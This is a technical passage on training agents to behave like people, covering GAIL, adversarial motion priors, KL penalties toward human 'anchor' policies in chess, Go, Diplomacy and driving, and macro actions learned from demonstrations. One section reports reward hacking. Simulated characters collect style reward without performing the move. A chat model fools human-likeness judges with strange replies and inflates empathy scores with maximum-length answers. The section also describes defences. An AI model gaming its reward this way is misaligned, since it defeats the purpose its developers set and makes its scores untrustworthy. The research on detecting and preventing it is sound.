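A step with $D = 0.1$ earns a reward of 0.11, one with $D = 0.5$ earns 0.69, and one with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.30. As the agent improves, the discriminator can detect fewer differences between its behaviour and the demonstrators'. If the agent visited the same states and took the same actions as often as the demonstrators, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere.

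Unlike a behavioural clone, a GAIL agent trains in the states it reaches itself, so it can learn that a small mistake is leading it away from human behaviour. But plain GAIL has no reward for the task, and it is often unstable because its reward changes whenever the discriminator does.

The approach can also fail for lack of relevant examples. Lin reports that neither cloning nor GAIL could handle hazards such as water pits in a racing game, so the cars often failed to complete a lap. Lin got better results by giving the agent a fixed reward for reaching the same states as chosen players, and a larger one if it also took the player's action there.

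### Task reward plus style reward

Peng and colleagues adapted GAIL to make simulated characters move like people while doing a task, a method they call *adversarial motion priors* (AMP). Motion-capture recordings show how a body moved but not which commands would make a simulated body move that way, so the AMP discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input. Each state is described by features such as joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of the hands and feet.

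Peng and colleagues train the discriminator to output 1 for a human transition and −1 for one produced by the agent. They then convert its output $D$ into a style reward between 0 and 1:

$$r^{\text{style}} = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

An output of 1 earns the full reward, 0 earns 0.75, and −1 earns nothing. To make training more stable, they also penalise the discriminator for reacting sharply to small changes in human data. The agent's total reward is

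$$r = w^{\text{task}}\, r^{\text{task}} + w^{\text{style}}\, r^{\text{style}}$$

The weights on the task and style rewards determine how much style reward the agent will give up for task reward. If both weights are 0.5, a movement that adds 0.1 to the task reward increases the total reward only if it lowers the style reward by less than 0.1. If the task weight is 0.9 and the style weight is 0.1, the same movement increases the total as long as it lowers the style reward by less than 0.9.

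Peng and colleagues weighted the task reward and the human-likeness reward equally. They trained a simulated humanoid to move in a given direction at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second, and trained the discriminator on about seven minutes of walking, jogging and running by eight people. The humanoid walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 metres per second and ran at about 4.5, although they had not specified when it should change gait. It earned 90% of the maximum task reward.

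The recordings also limited what the character could do. With only walking clips, it never ran, could not reach the higher speeds, and earned just 46%. A style reward can therefore hold an agent back when the task requires something the recorded people did not do.

Characters trained on motion clips can still learn behaviour that the clips don't show. One trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Another learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards.

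### Humanoid robots

Roboticists now use AMP widely to make humanoid robots walk more naturally. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a reward weighted 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, and a discriminator trained on 127 human walking clips.

In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a style reward always helps. They taught a physical robot to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. The style reward, AMP, made learning faster and steadier for the first three. They turned it off for running and jumping because their human recordings contained few movements large or explosive enough, and the discriminator would have penalised the robot for using its full strength. They report that using AMP selectively worked better than using it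 for everything.

The learned term was a small part of Wu and colleagues' reward. For walking, it could add at most 0.06 per step, alongside many hand-written terms for posture, speed, foot height and smooth actions. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) cites earlier work in which AMP replaced complex hand-written rewards, but Wu and colleagues used the two together.

A discriminator also cannot score anything missing from its inputs. AMP's discriminator scores how a body moves but not the forces behind the movement, so in *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one on momentum and contact forces instead. Their humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than an AMP-trained one could and recovered in about half the time. However, they computed their reference movements by optimisation, so the result shows better balance rather than closer resemblance to people.

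### When the agent exploits the classifier

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, some agents collected style reward without doing what the recording showed. A character meant to copy a front flip learned to shuffle forwards, which kept it from falling. Another, whose discriminator was not given joint speeds, held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. With large and varied sets of clips, agents also tended to imitate only a few of the behaviours.

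*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) encountered a severe form of it in *Echo-N1*, when they trained a chat model to write more like a person. The model received a reward of 1 when a judge classified its reply as human and 0 otherwise. They first used general-purpose language models as judges, and the reward kept rising while the replies became strange.

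Zhang and colleagues collected some of these replies as a test set of hard cases. They then trained two judges, one given only the reply and the other also given the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading general-purpose models | 42–51% | 13–32% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

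Zhang and colleagues found that only the judge that saw both the reply and the conversation was usable for training, even though it did badly on the hard cases. The judge that saw only the reply looks better on these figures, but using it as a reward again led to severe hacking, as the model learned to write natural-sounding sentences that did not make sense in the conversation. A classifier's accuracy on stored examples is therefore poor evidence of how reliable it will be once an agent is trained to maximise its score.

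To make the second judge harder to fool, the researchers altered human conversations in its training data. In some, they replaced the last reply with one written by a language model. In others, they swapped the user's last message with one from a different conversation, so that the judge had to learn to detect whether a reply fitted the user's message.

It is less clear how much the reward improved the finished model. On the human-likeness part of a public role-play test, the original model scored 2.85. Training it on example conversations raised the score to 3.08, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 3.12.

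Zhang and colleagues tried other defences against reward hacking on a separate reward for empathy. One scoring model learned to give long replies higher scores, and the chat model soon wrote replies of the maximum permitted length. Scoring each reply against a good reference answer delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the graded score with a better-or-worse verdict also delayed it, but neither change prevented it.

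Adversarial imitation partly protects against agents that exploit flaws in the discriminator to appear human-like. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, so a trick that works today may stop working after the next update, whereas a fixed discriminator would keep rewarding it. These updates also keep changing the reward, which is a large part of why adversarial training is unstable.

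Some roboticists have gone back to a fixed model, but use it to give the robot a specific movement to match at each moment. This makes the reward less likely to mistake a shuffle for a flip. *RuN* (2025) describes *generative motion priors*, in which a frozen model of human movement produces the reference trajectory, and reports more natural and stable motion than with a discriminator. Another defence is to penalise the agent directly for departing from a fixed model of what people would do.

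## Holding the agent close to a model of human behaviour

An *anchor policy* stays fixed while the agent trains, unlike a discriminator. It is usually a behavioural clone, and researchers penalise the agent when its action probabilities differ from the clone's. The agent can still outperform the people it learned from, as long as each departure from the clone increases its reward by more than the penalty.

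### The objective and its solution

Papers on this method usually write $\tau$ for the anchor, a letter that earlier sections used for trajectories, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r_t - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\tau(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If $\lambda$ is very large, the agent copies the anchor.

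The solution is easiest to see for a single decision. Let $Q(a)$ be the return the agent expects after action $a$, net of any later penalties. The agent chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation for language models, and the same steps work for any agent. A constant $c$ enforces the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ is zero:

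$$Q(a) - \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent therefore starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the expected return.

Suppose that people at a door grasp the handle with probability 0.9 and push it with probability 0.1, and that grasping is worth 0.5 and pushing 1.0. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $0.9 \times e^{0.5} = 1.48$ and $0.1 \times e^{1} = 0.27$, so the agent pushes with probability 0.15. The probability rises to 0.58 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.94 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The two actions are equally likely when $\lambda \ln 9$ equals the difference in value, 0.5, or at $\lambda \approx 0.23$.

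Only the ratio of $Q$ to $\lambda$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one task is therefore a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$ in a task with a different scale of rewards.

The penalty also limits how far the agent can stray from the anchor. Copying the anchor gives a penalty of zero, so the agent departs from it only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If the available rewards differ by at most $D$, the KL divergence can be at most $D/\lambda$. Jacob and colleagues proved a version of this limit for the algorithm they used in the board game Diplomacy.

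This limit applies to each decision separately, so small departures can still lead the agent into situations that people rarely reach. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, use a broader class of objectives, including a penalty for visiting states and taking actions there more or less often than people do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, their method found strategies that differed only slightly from observed human play and earned more for each player.

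### Forbidding an action or discouraging it

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The objective above uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, the *agent-first* penalty. If people never take an action $a$, then $\tau(a)$ is zero. The penalty becomes infinite if the agent gives $a$ any probability, so the agent never takes it, however large the reward.

The *anchor-first* penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, weights each action by how often people take it. An action that people never take increases the penalty only indirectly, by taking probability away from the actions people do take. The penalty becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to any action that people take. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, states these properties formally.

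With the anchor-first penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{c - Q(a)}$$

for every action that people take, where $c$ is again set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both penalties to the door example. The last two rows add a third action, a backhanded push worth 2.0 that no demonstrator ever used.

| Action and penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
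|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary push, agent-first | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary push, anchor-first | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Backhanded push, agent-first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backhanded push, anchor-first | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The penalties have similar effects on the ordinary push, but the anchor-first one barely restrains the backhanded push once $\lambda$ is small.

In practice, the agent-first penalty rarely rules out any action, because a neural network usually gives every action some small probability. If the anchor in this example gave the backhanded push a probability of one in a million, an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ would use it 17% of the time. The agent's behaviour then depends on how accurately the clone estimates the probability of very rare actions, and a small set of recordings contains almost no information about them.

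An anchor-first penalty suits incomplete recordings better, because it lets the agent do sensible things that no one recorded. But it also makes the agent keep some probability on everything the anchor does, including its mistakes.

Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty. They usually train a model on example responses, freeze a copy as the reference, and then train the model to earn high scores from a reward model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference contributes fluency and information about which responses are reasonable, and staying near it keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are informative. The better direction for the penalty seems to depend on the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results in mathematics with the agent-first penalty, probably because the opposite direction kept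 the model's output too varied. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite, but its reference was a rough one derived from the current model, so strict imitation would have been a poor goal. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average, so the reference changes during training.

### Better moves and better predictions in chess and Go

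In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found a range of settings in which both reward and human-likeness improved, although an anchor might be expected to force a trade-off between them.

They did not train a new agent. They took networks that predict human moves and added *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. At each position in a simulated game, the search tries the move with the highest value of

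$$Q(a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the estimated result after move $a$, $\tau(a)$ is the network's probability that a person would play it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries at that position. The second term favours moves that people often play and that the search has rarely tried. The program's final probability for a move is that move's share of the tries.

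In 2020, Grill and colleagues showed that this procedure approximately maximises expected reward minus an anchor-first KL penalty. With a fixed number of simulations, a larger $c_{\text{puct}}$ means a stronger penalty. Standard game-playing programs were therefore already using an anchor, though usually to guide the search rather than to make it play like a person.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three of the original Maia networks. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often the top choice matched the human move, with 50 simulations per move.

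| Players predicted | Network alone | $c_{\text{puct}} = 10$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but much larger than the standard error of about 0.1 points. Search also improved a likelihood measure after the researchers adjusted how the program turned search results into probabilities.

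They then played 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the network alone. Most settings raised both the win rate and the accuracy of prediction. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games while still predicting people better than the network alone. The network alone was not a demanding opponent, because it picked moves at random according to its probabilities. The researchers did not play the program against people, so they could not say exactly how strong it was.

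With weaker anchoring, the trade-off appears. At $c_{\text{puct}} = 0.5$, search made every network worse at predicting people.

### Why planning makes a program more human-like

This is probably because strong players also look ahead. A network that imitates them in one step learns which moves they tend to play in similar positions, but it may miss the calculation behind a particular move. Search supplies some of that calculation.

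The pattern across ratings fits this account. At the best setting, search added 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The best $c_{\text{puct}}$ was lower for the strongest group, which suggests that small differences in value influence their choices more. Search also helped more in slower games, where people have more time to think.

Too much search harms predictions of weak players most. At the weakest anchoring, accuracy was 3.7 points below that of the network alone for players rated 1100, but only 0.8 points below for those rated 1900. Presumably the search found moves that the weaker players would have missed.

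The formula $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ can therefore serve as a rough model of how a person chooses actions, as well as a rule for how an agent should. The anchor $\tau$ represents habit and $Q$ represents calculation. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes *quantal response*, an older model from economics in which people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them.

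Search may instead simply correct errors that a better network would not make. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), search raised a more accurate network's accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, so part of the earlier gain may have come from weaknesses in the Maia networks. This wouldn't explain why the gain grew so steadily with rating, unless the networks were also worse at learning from stronger players. Before Jacob and colleagues tried a different range of settings, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had used a standard engine's settings and found that search made predictions much worse. *Matilda* continues research on the idea, using a frozen network that can imitate Go players of a chosen rank.

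### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a better test than chess of whether an anchor helps an agent cooperate with people, because in chess an opponent's mistake can only help. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Units can support another player's units, and a player who never cooperates has little chance of winning. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

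Ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL. Before each turn, it simulates many rounds of the decision. In each round, every simulated player shifts towards actions that would have done well against the others' choices so far, but incurs an agent-first penalty for behaving differently from a clone of human players. They changed the direction of the penalty to make the mathematics easier, and reported that the choice was not critical.

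With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted people better than that search did. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the clone did, possibly in part because the search looked only one turn ahead.

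Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, applied the anchor during training. Their agents, called Diplodocus, learned by self-play, using an extended version of piKL to choose every player's move. The extension replaces the single $\lambda$ with several values, so each simulated player may have a high $\lambda$, which makes it mostly follow human habits, or a low one, which makes it mostly pursue reward.

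When Diplodocus plays, it models every player as having a $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own moves with a $\lambda$ of 0.0001. The exception is the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to get more varied and human-like openings. Its own choices are therefore only lightly anchored to the model of human play, which mainly affects its predictions of other players' moves. This makes Diplodocus a better example of a human-compatible agent than of a human-like one.

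The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The contractor paid participants by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
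|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with an anchor, $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with an anchor, $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Maximises reward against a human clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents, and cover everyone who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer and supports the argument that self-play alone produces conventions people do not share.

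A separate test against a mixture of other agents gives a more informative comparison with BRBot. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%, all with a standard error of 1%. BRBot had learned to exploit a clone that makes more bad moves than people do. Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

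The Diplomacy agent DNVI began self-play with networks trained on human games but had no penalty for departing from them. Its moves became less and less like people's as training went on, whereas Diplodocus-High, which had such a penalty, improved its score and continued to predict human moves well. Starting from human behaviour was evidently not enough in Diplomacy, although it seemed to be enough for the robot hand that learned to open doors from demonstrations.

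Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied similar methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Their agent did better than expert players when teamed with a varied group of people. It also did better than an agent trained simply to respond to a model that imitates people.

### The first anchored drivers

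Driving differs from these games because nobody has a complete reward for it. A game of Diplomacy ends with a score, but a reward for reaching the destination without crashing leaves out most of what people expect from a driver, so the agent has to learn the rest from the anchor.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained agents in self-play, using an anchor-first penalty to keep them close to the clone. The agents' only reward was 1 for reaching a destination. When they drove among copies of themselves, about 93% reached their goals with or without the penalty.

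The difference appeared when the researchers put a single agent into recorded traffic, where the other cars replayed what real drivers had done. In the scenes used for training, unanchored agents collided in 24% of trips and anchored ones in 10%. The agents' average distance from the recorded human paths was 1.32 without anchoring and 0.54 with it. In the videos, the anchored agents kept more distance from other cars. An agent that expects all other drivers to be copies of itself can drive closer to them than human reaction times would allow.

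*SPACeR* replaced the small clone with a large traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings, and used an agent-first penalty. On Waymo's realism score, self-play without an anchor reached 0.710, the 2024 method 0.716 and *SPACeR* 0.741. The large model was not essential, since agents trained with a much smaller anchor, which itself scored only 0.636, still reached 0.732.

*SPACeR* also tested rewarding agents for actions that had a high probability under the anchor, without a KL penalty. This did not help, as realism was 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the task reward alone and 0.73 with the KL penalty. The door example suggests why. An agent that maximises the average of $\ln \tau(a)$ will always grasp the handle, because $\ln 0.9$ is greater than $\ln 0.1$. The KL penalty is zero only if the agent grasps 90% of the time and pushes 10% of the time, so it preserves the variety in human behaviour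 that a reward for likelihood removes.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data an anchor needs. They trained clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving, using only the movements of Waymo's own cars while an expert drove them by hand. They then froze each clone and trained a new policy from scratch in self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They used an anchor-first penalty with $\lambda = 0.075$ and applied it in the states the agent itself reached. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

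The agents were rewarded only for arriving safely, whereas Gigaflow needed nine tuned reward terms. The comparisons were an unanchored agent with the same reward and SMART, an imitation model trained on the full 52-day Waymo dataset. The table gives results in 10,000 new scenes, where one car followed the policy and all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Trips completed cleanly |
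|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

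A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. This excludes cases where a replayed car, which cannot react, hits the agent from behind.

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. But the agent left the road more than twice as often, so the share of trips completed without failure hardly changed. The agent may have picked up some of the clone's bad steering through the anchor. In the 2024 study, agents also left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger.

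The remaining collisions were less severe. Researchers measure severity by how much a crash changes a car's speed, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The share of at-fault collisions with a change above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Only 62 at-fault collisions remained, so the 2.0% represents about one crash and is a rough estimate.

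The anchored agents also drove more like people. They left larger gaps, gave way at junctions, avoided cutting in and rushed less, taking 64 steps per trip instead of 38. The unanchored agent's error was mostly in its timing. On average, it was 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver, but only 2.4 metres to the side. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

An anchor trained on 30 minutes of data raised the agent's Waymo realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data brought no further improvement. SMART scored higher, at 0.755, but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the agent with the 30-minute anchor. Sensible driving can also score poorly. *SPACeR* describes a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the agent received a low score for driving safely straight on.

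By itself, the 30-minute clone completed only 37% of trips cleanly in recorded traffic, while the agent anchored to it completed 97%. Self-play gives the agent long practice in recovering from unfamiliar situations where a clone fails, and the reward teaches it not to crash. The clone then only has to influence which of the many safe ways to reach its destination the agent prefers.

### What remains uncertain about the driving results

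The 30-minute figure covers only the recordings used to train the anchor. The best agents also practised in 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the maps, the starting positions and the destinations that real road users had reached. With a 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell from 14% to 0.7% as the number of scenes grew from 10 to 50,000. The comparison with the unanchored agent is still fair because it had the same scenes, but the method needs much more than half an hour of recorded traffic.

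Replayed drivers are also a weak substitute for people because they don't brake or swerve in response to the agent. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the other cars followed simple rules to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The table gives the at-fault collision rates for the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. The standard errors are at most half a point.

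| Anchor | Replayed drivers | Rule-based drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The anchor appears to help less when other cars can react, and with the 3-hour anchor the difference is too small to rely on. SMART's at-fault collision rate with replayed drivers in these scenes was 2.7%, so the anchored agents largely lose their advantage over imitation in the hardest traffic. Rule-based cars are not people either, and researchers working on Hanabi face the same difficulty. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses human-like programs as test partners and acknowledges that only games with real people can validate them. The Diplomacy agents passed a test with real people, but the driving agents have not yet had one.

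It is not yet known what makes a good anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how the result depends on the clone's skill or on how varied its choices are, or exactly how reinforcement learning corrects its mistakes. An agent anchored to a clone trained on ten minutes of data collided more often overall than one with no anchor, while 30 hours of data did little better than three. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky had raised the more basic question of whether a KL penalty can make up for the parts of good driving that the reward leaves out. A penalty on each action measures only how unusual the action is, so the agent cannot learn from it which unusual actions are dangerous.

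## Building the agent's actions out of human movements

An agent under a KL penalty can still push a door handle with the back of its hand if the reward outweighs the penalty. A stricter approach removes such movements from the agent's options. The agent picks from a short list of movements learned from human demonstrations instead of setting 28 joint targets at every step, and reinforcement learning only has to find which movement earns the most reward in each situation. Guo and colleagues did this for the robot hand with a method called Macro Action Quantization (MAQ).

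### Longer actions

A *macro action* is a fixed sequence of basic actions that an agent carries out as one unit. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed a more flexible unit, the *option*. An option is a policy that can respond to what happens while it runs. It has a set of states in which it can start and a probability of stopping in each state. In Pac-Man, "left, left, up" is a macro action, and "go to the nearest pill" is an option.

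In *Learning Options from Demonstrations*, Tamassia, Zambetta and colleagues extracted options from recorded Pac-Man games. Their algorithm works backwards through a game, starting with the final state as the player's goal. At each earlier step, it computes the best move towards the current goal. If the player made a different move, they were presumably pursuing a different goal, so the algorithm sets the new goal to the state that move led to. The four most frequent kinds of goal became options.

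Their agent could choose these options or any of the basic moves, so the options guided its learning without restricting its play. Skill priors similarly make an agent more likely to try skills that appear in recorded data, without ruling out other behaviour.

Adding macro actions to the basic ones often makes exploration worse, as Hosu, Rebedea and Pascanu point out in *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions*. Macro actions reduce the number of decisions in an episode but increase the number of choices at each one. An agent that has only a few macro actions, and no basic ones, avoids this problem.

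### A short menu for each state

In *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) replaced the basic actions altogether. They trained a network on the human demonstrations to suggest ten actions for the current state. The agent still chose one step at a time, but it had to pick one of those ten. By comparison, an action in the Adroit tasks consists of at least 24 numbers, so even two possible values per number would give more than 16 million combinations.

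The network minimises

$$-\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \Psi_k(s) - a\rVert^2}{\eta}\right)$$

where $a$ is the demonstrator's action, $\Psi_k(s)$ is the network's $k$-th suggestion and $\eta$ is a temperature. The loss is low if at least one suggestion is close to what the demonstrator did. With a single suggestion, training is the same as ordinary cloning with a squared error.

Suppose people pass the pillar equally often one metre to the left and one metre to the right, and the network makes two suggestions. At a temperature of $\eta = 1$, suggesting both routes gives a loss of −0.02 and suggesting the middle twice gives 0.31, so training keeps the suggestions apart. At $\eta = 10$, the losses are −0.51 and −0.59, so both suggestions move to the middle, where the agent would hit the pillar. If the temperature is very low, one close suggestion is enough for a low loss, and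 the others can drift to actions that no demonstrator took. Dadashi and colleagues saw both effects in a simple grid world.

In *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the menu by *vector quantisation*, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest entry, or code, in a small learned table called a codebook. Each code stands for one action, and a second network, the decoder, works out the details of that action from the code and the current state. When they left out the state, the average score of one of their agents on three simulated walking and running tasks fell from 47 to 7.

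Their agents learned *offline*, meaning entirely from recorded data. MAQ uses the same kind of codebook for agents that also practise, and each of its codes stands for several actions in a row.

### What MAQ tries to maximise

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of human action sequences, and let $H$ be the length of a segment. At step $t$, Guo and colleagues want the agent to find

$$m^\star = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1}\, r_{t+H-1}\,\big]$$

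Here $m^\star$ is the sequence of $H$ actions, among those people have produced, that earns the most discounted reward. The agent carries it out, then solves the problem again from where it ends up. Engineers call this *receding-horizon control*. In general, such a controller may carry out only the first few actions of its plan before planning again, but MAQ always carries out all $H$.

Searching every recorded segment at each decision would be slow, so MAQ learns a compact substitute for $\mathcal{H}$ before reinforcement learning begins.

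### Turning nine steps into one code

MAQ slides a window of $H$ steps along each demonstration. With $H = 9$, the first segment covers steps 1 to 9, the next covers steps 2 to 10, and so on. An average door demonstration of 269 steps yields 261 overlapping segments, and the 22 training demonstrations yield about 5,700. MAQ stores each segment with its starting state.

It then trains a *conditional vector-quantised autoencoder*, which compresses each segment and tries to rebuild it:

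1. The encoder takes the starting state and the nine actions, and outputs a vector $e$ of 256 numbers.
2. A lookup replaces $e$ with the nearest code in the codebook, $e_k$.
3. The decoder takes $e_k$ and the starting state, and outputs nine actions.

"Conditional" means that both networks also receive the state. Nine actions in the door task come to 252 numbers, so the encoder's output is no smaller than the segment, and all the compression happens in the lookup. With 16 codes, the chosen code identifies only which of 16 kinds of movement the person made, and the decoder has to infer the rest from the state.

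If $m$ is the original segment and $\tilde m$ is the rebuilt one, the loss is

$$\lVert m - \tilde m\rVert^2 \;+\; \lVert \mathrm{sg}[e] - e_k\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2$$

Here sg stands for "stop gradient" and marks a quantity that training treats as fixed.

| Term | What it adjusts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, $\lVert m - \tilde m\rVert^2$ | Encoder and decoder | The rebuilt actions get closer to the person's |
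| Codebook, $\lVert \mathrm{sg}[e] - e_k\rVert^2$ | The chosen code | The code moves towards the segments that use it |
| Commitment, $\beta\lVert e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2$ | Encoder | The encoder's output stays near the code |

In the standard design, the reconstruction error bypasses the lookup on its way back to the encoder, so the codes would never move without the codebook term. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25, so at any given distance the pull on a code towards the encoder's output is four times as strong as the pull on the output towards the code. The codes therefore mostly follow the encoder's output, and the commitment term keeps that output from drifting away from them.

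This training takes less than five minutes, compared with an hour or more for the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Choosing among 16 movements

During reinforcement learning, the policy takes the state as input and assigns a probability to each code. The agent samples a code, and the decoder turns the code and the state into nine actions. The hand performs all nine before the policy receives the state again.

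Guo and colleagues used 16 codes and nine-step segments with RLPD and with IQL (implicit Q-learning), an algorithm that learns from recordings before it practises. They used eight codes and eight-step segments with SAC.

A 200-step episode contains 22 full nine-step segments, plus two steps of another, so the agent chooses one of 16 codes about 22 times. An ordinary agent would set 28 continuous numbers at each of the 200 steps. The agent still has plenty to learn, because there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sequences of 22 codes. But even a random choice produces nine steps of coordinated movement, which is probably much more likely to bring the hand to the handle than moving the joints at random.

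Taken literally, the objective would make the agent short-sighted, because it counts only the reward within the current segment. Suppose one segment earns 0.5 and leads to no later reward, while another starts a grip that earns nothing yet but leads to a reward of 10 after 45 steps. The agent would choose the segment that earns 0.5.

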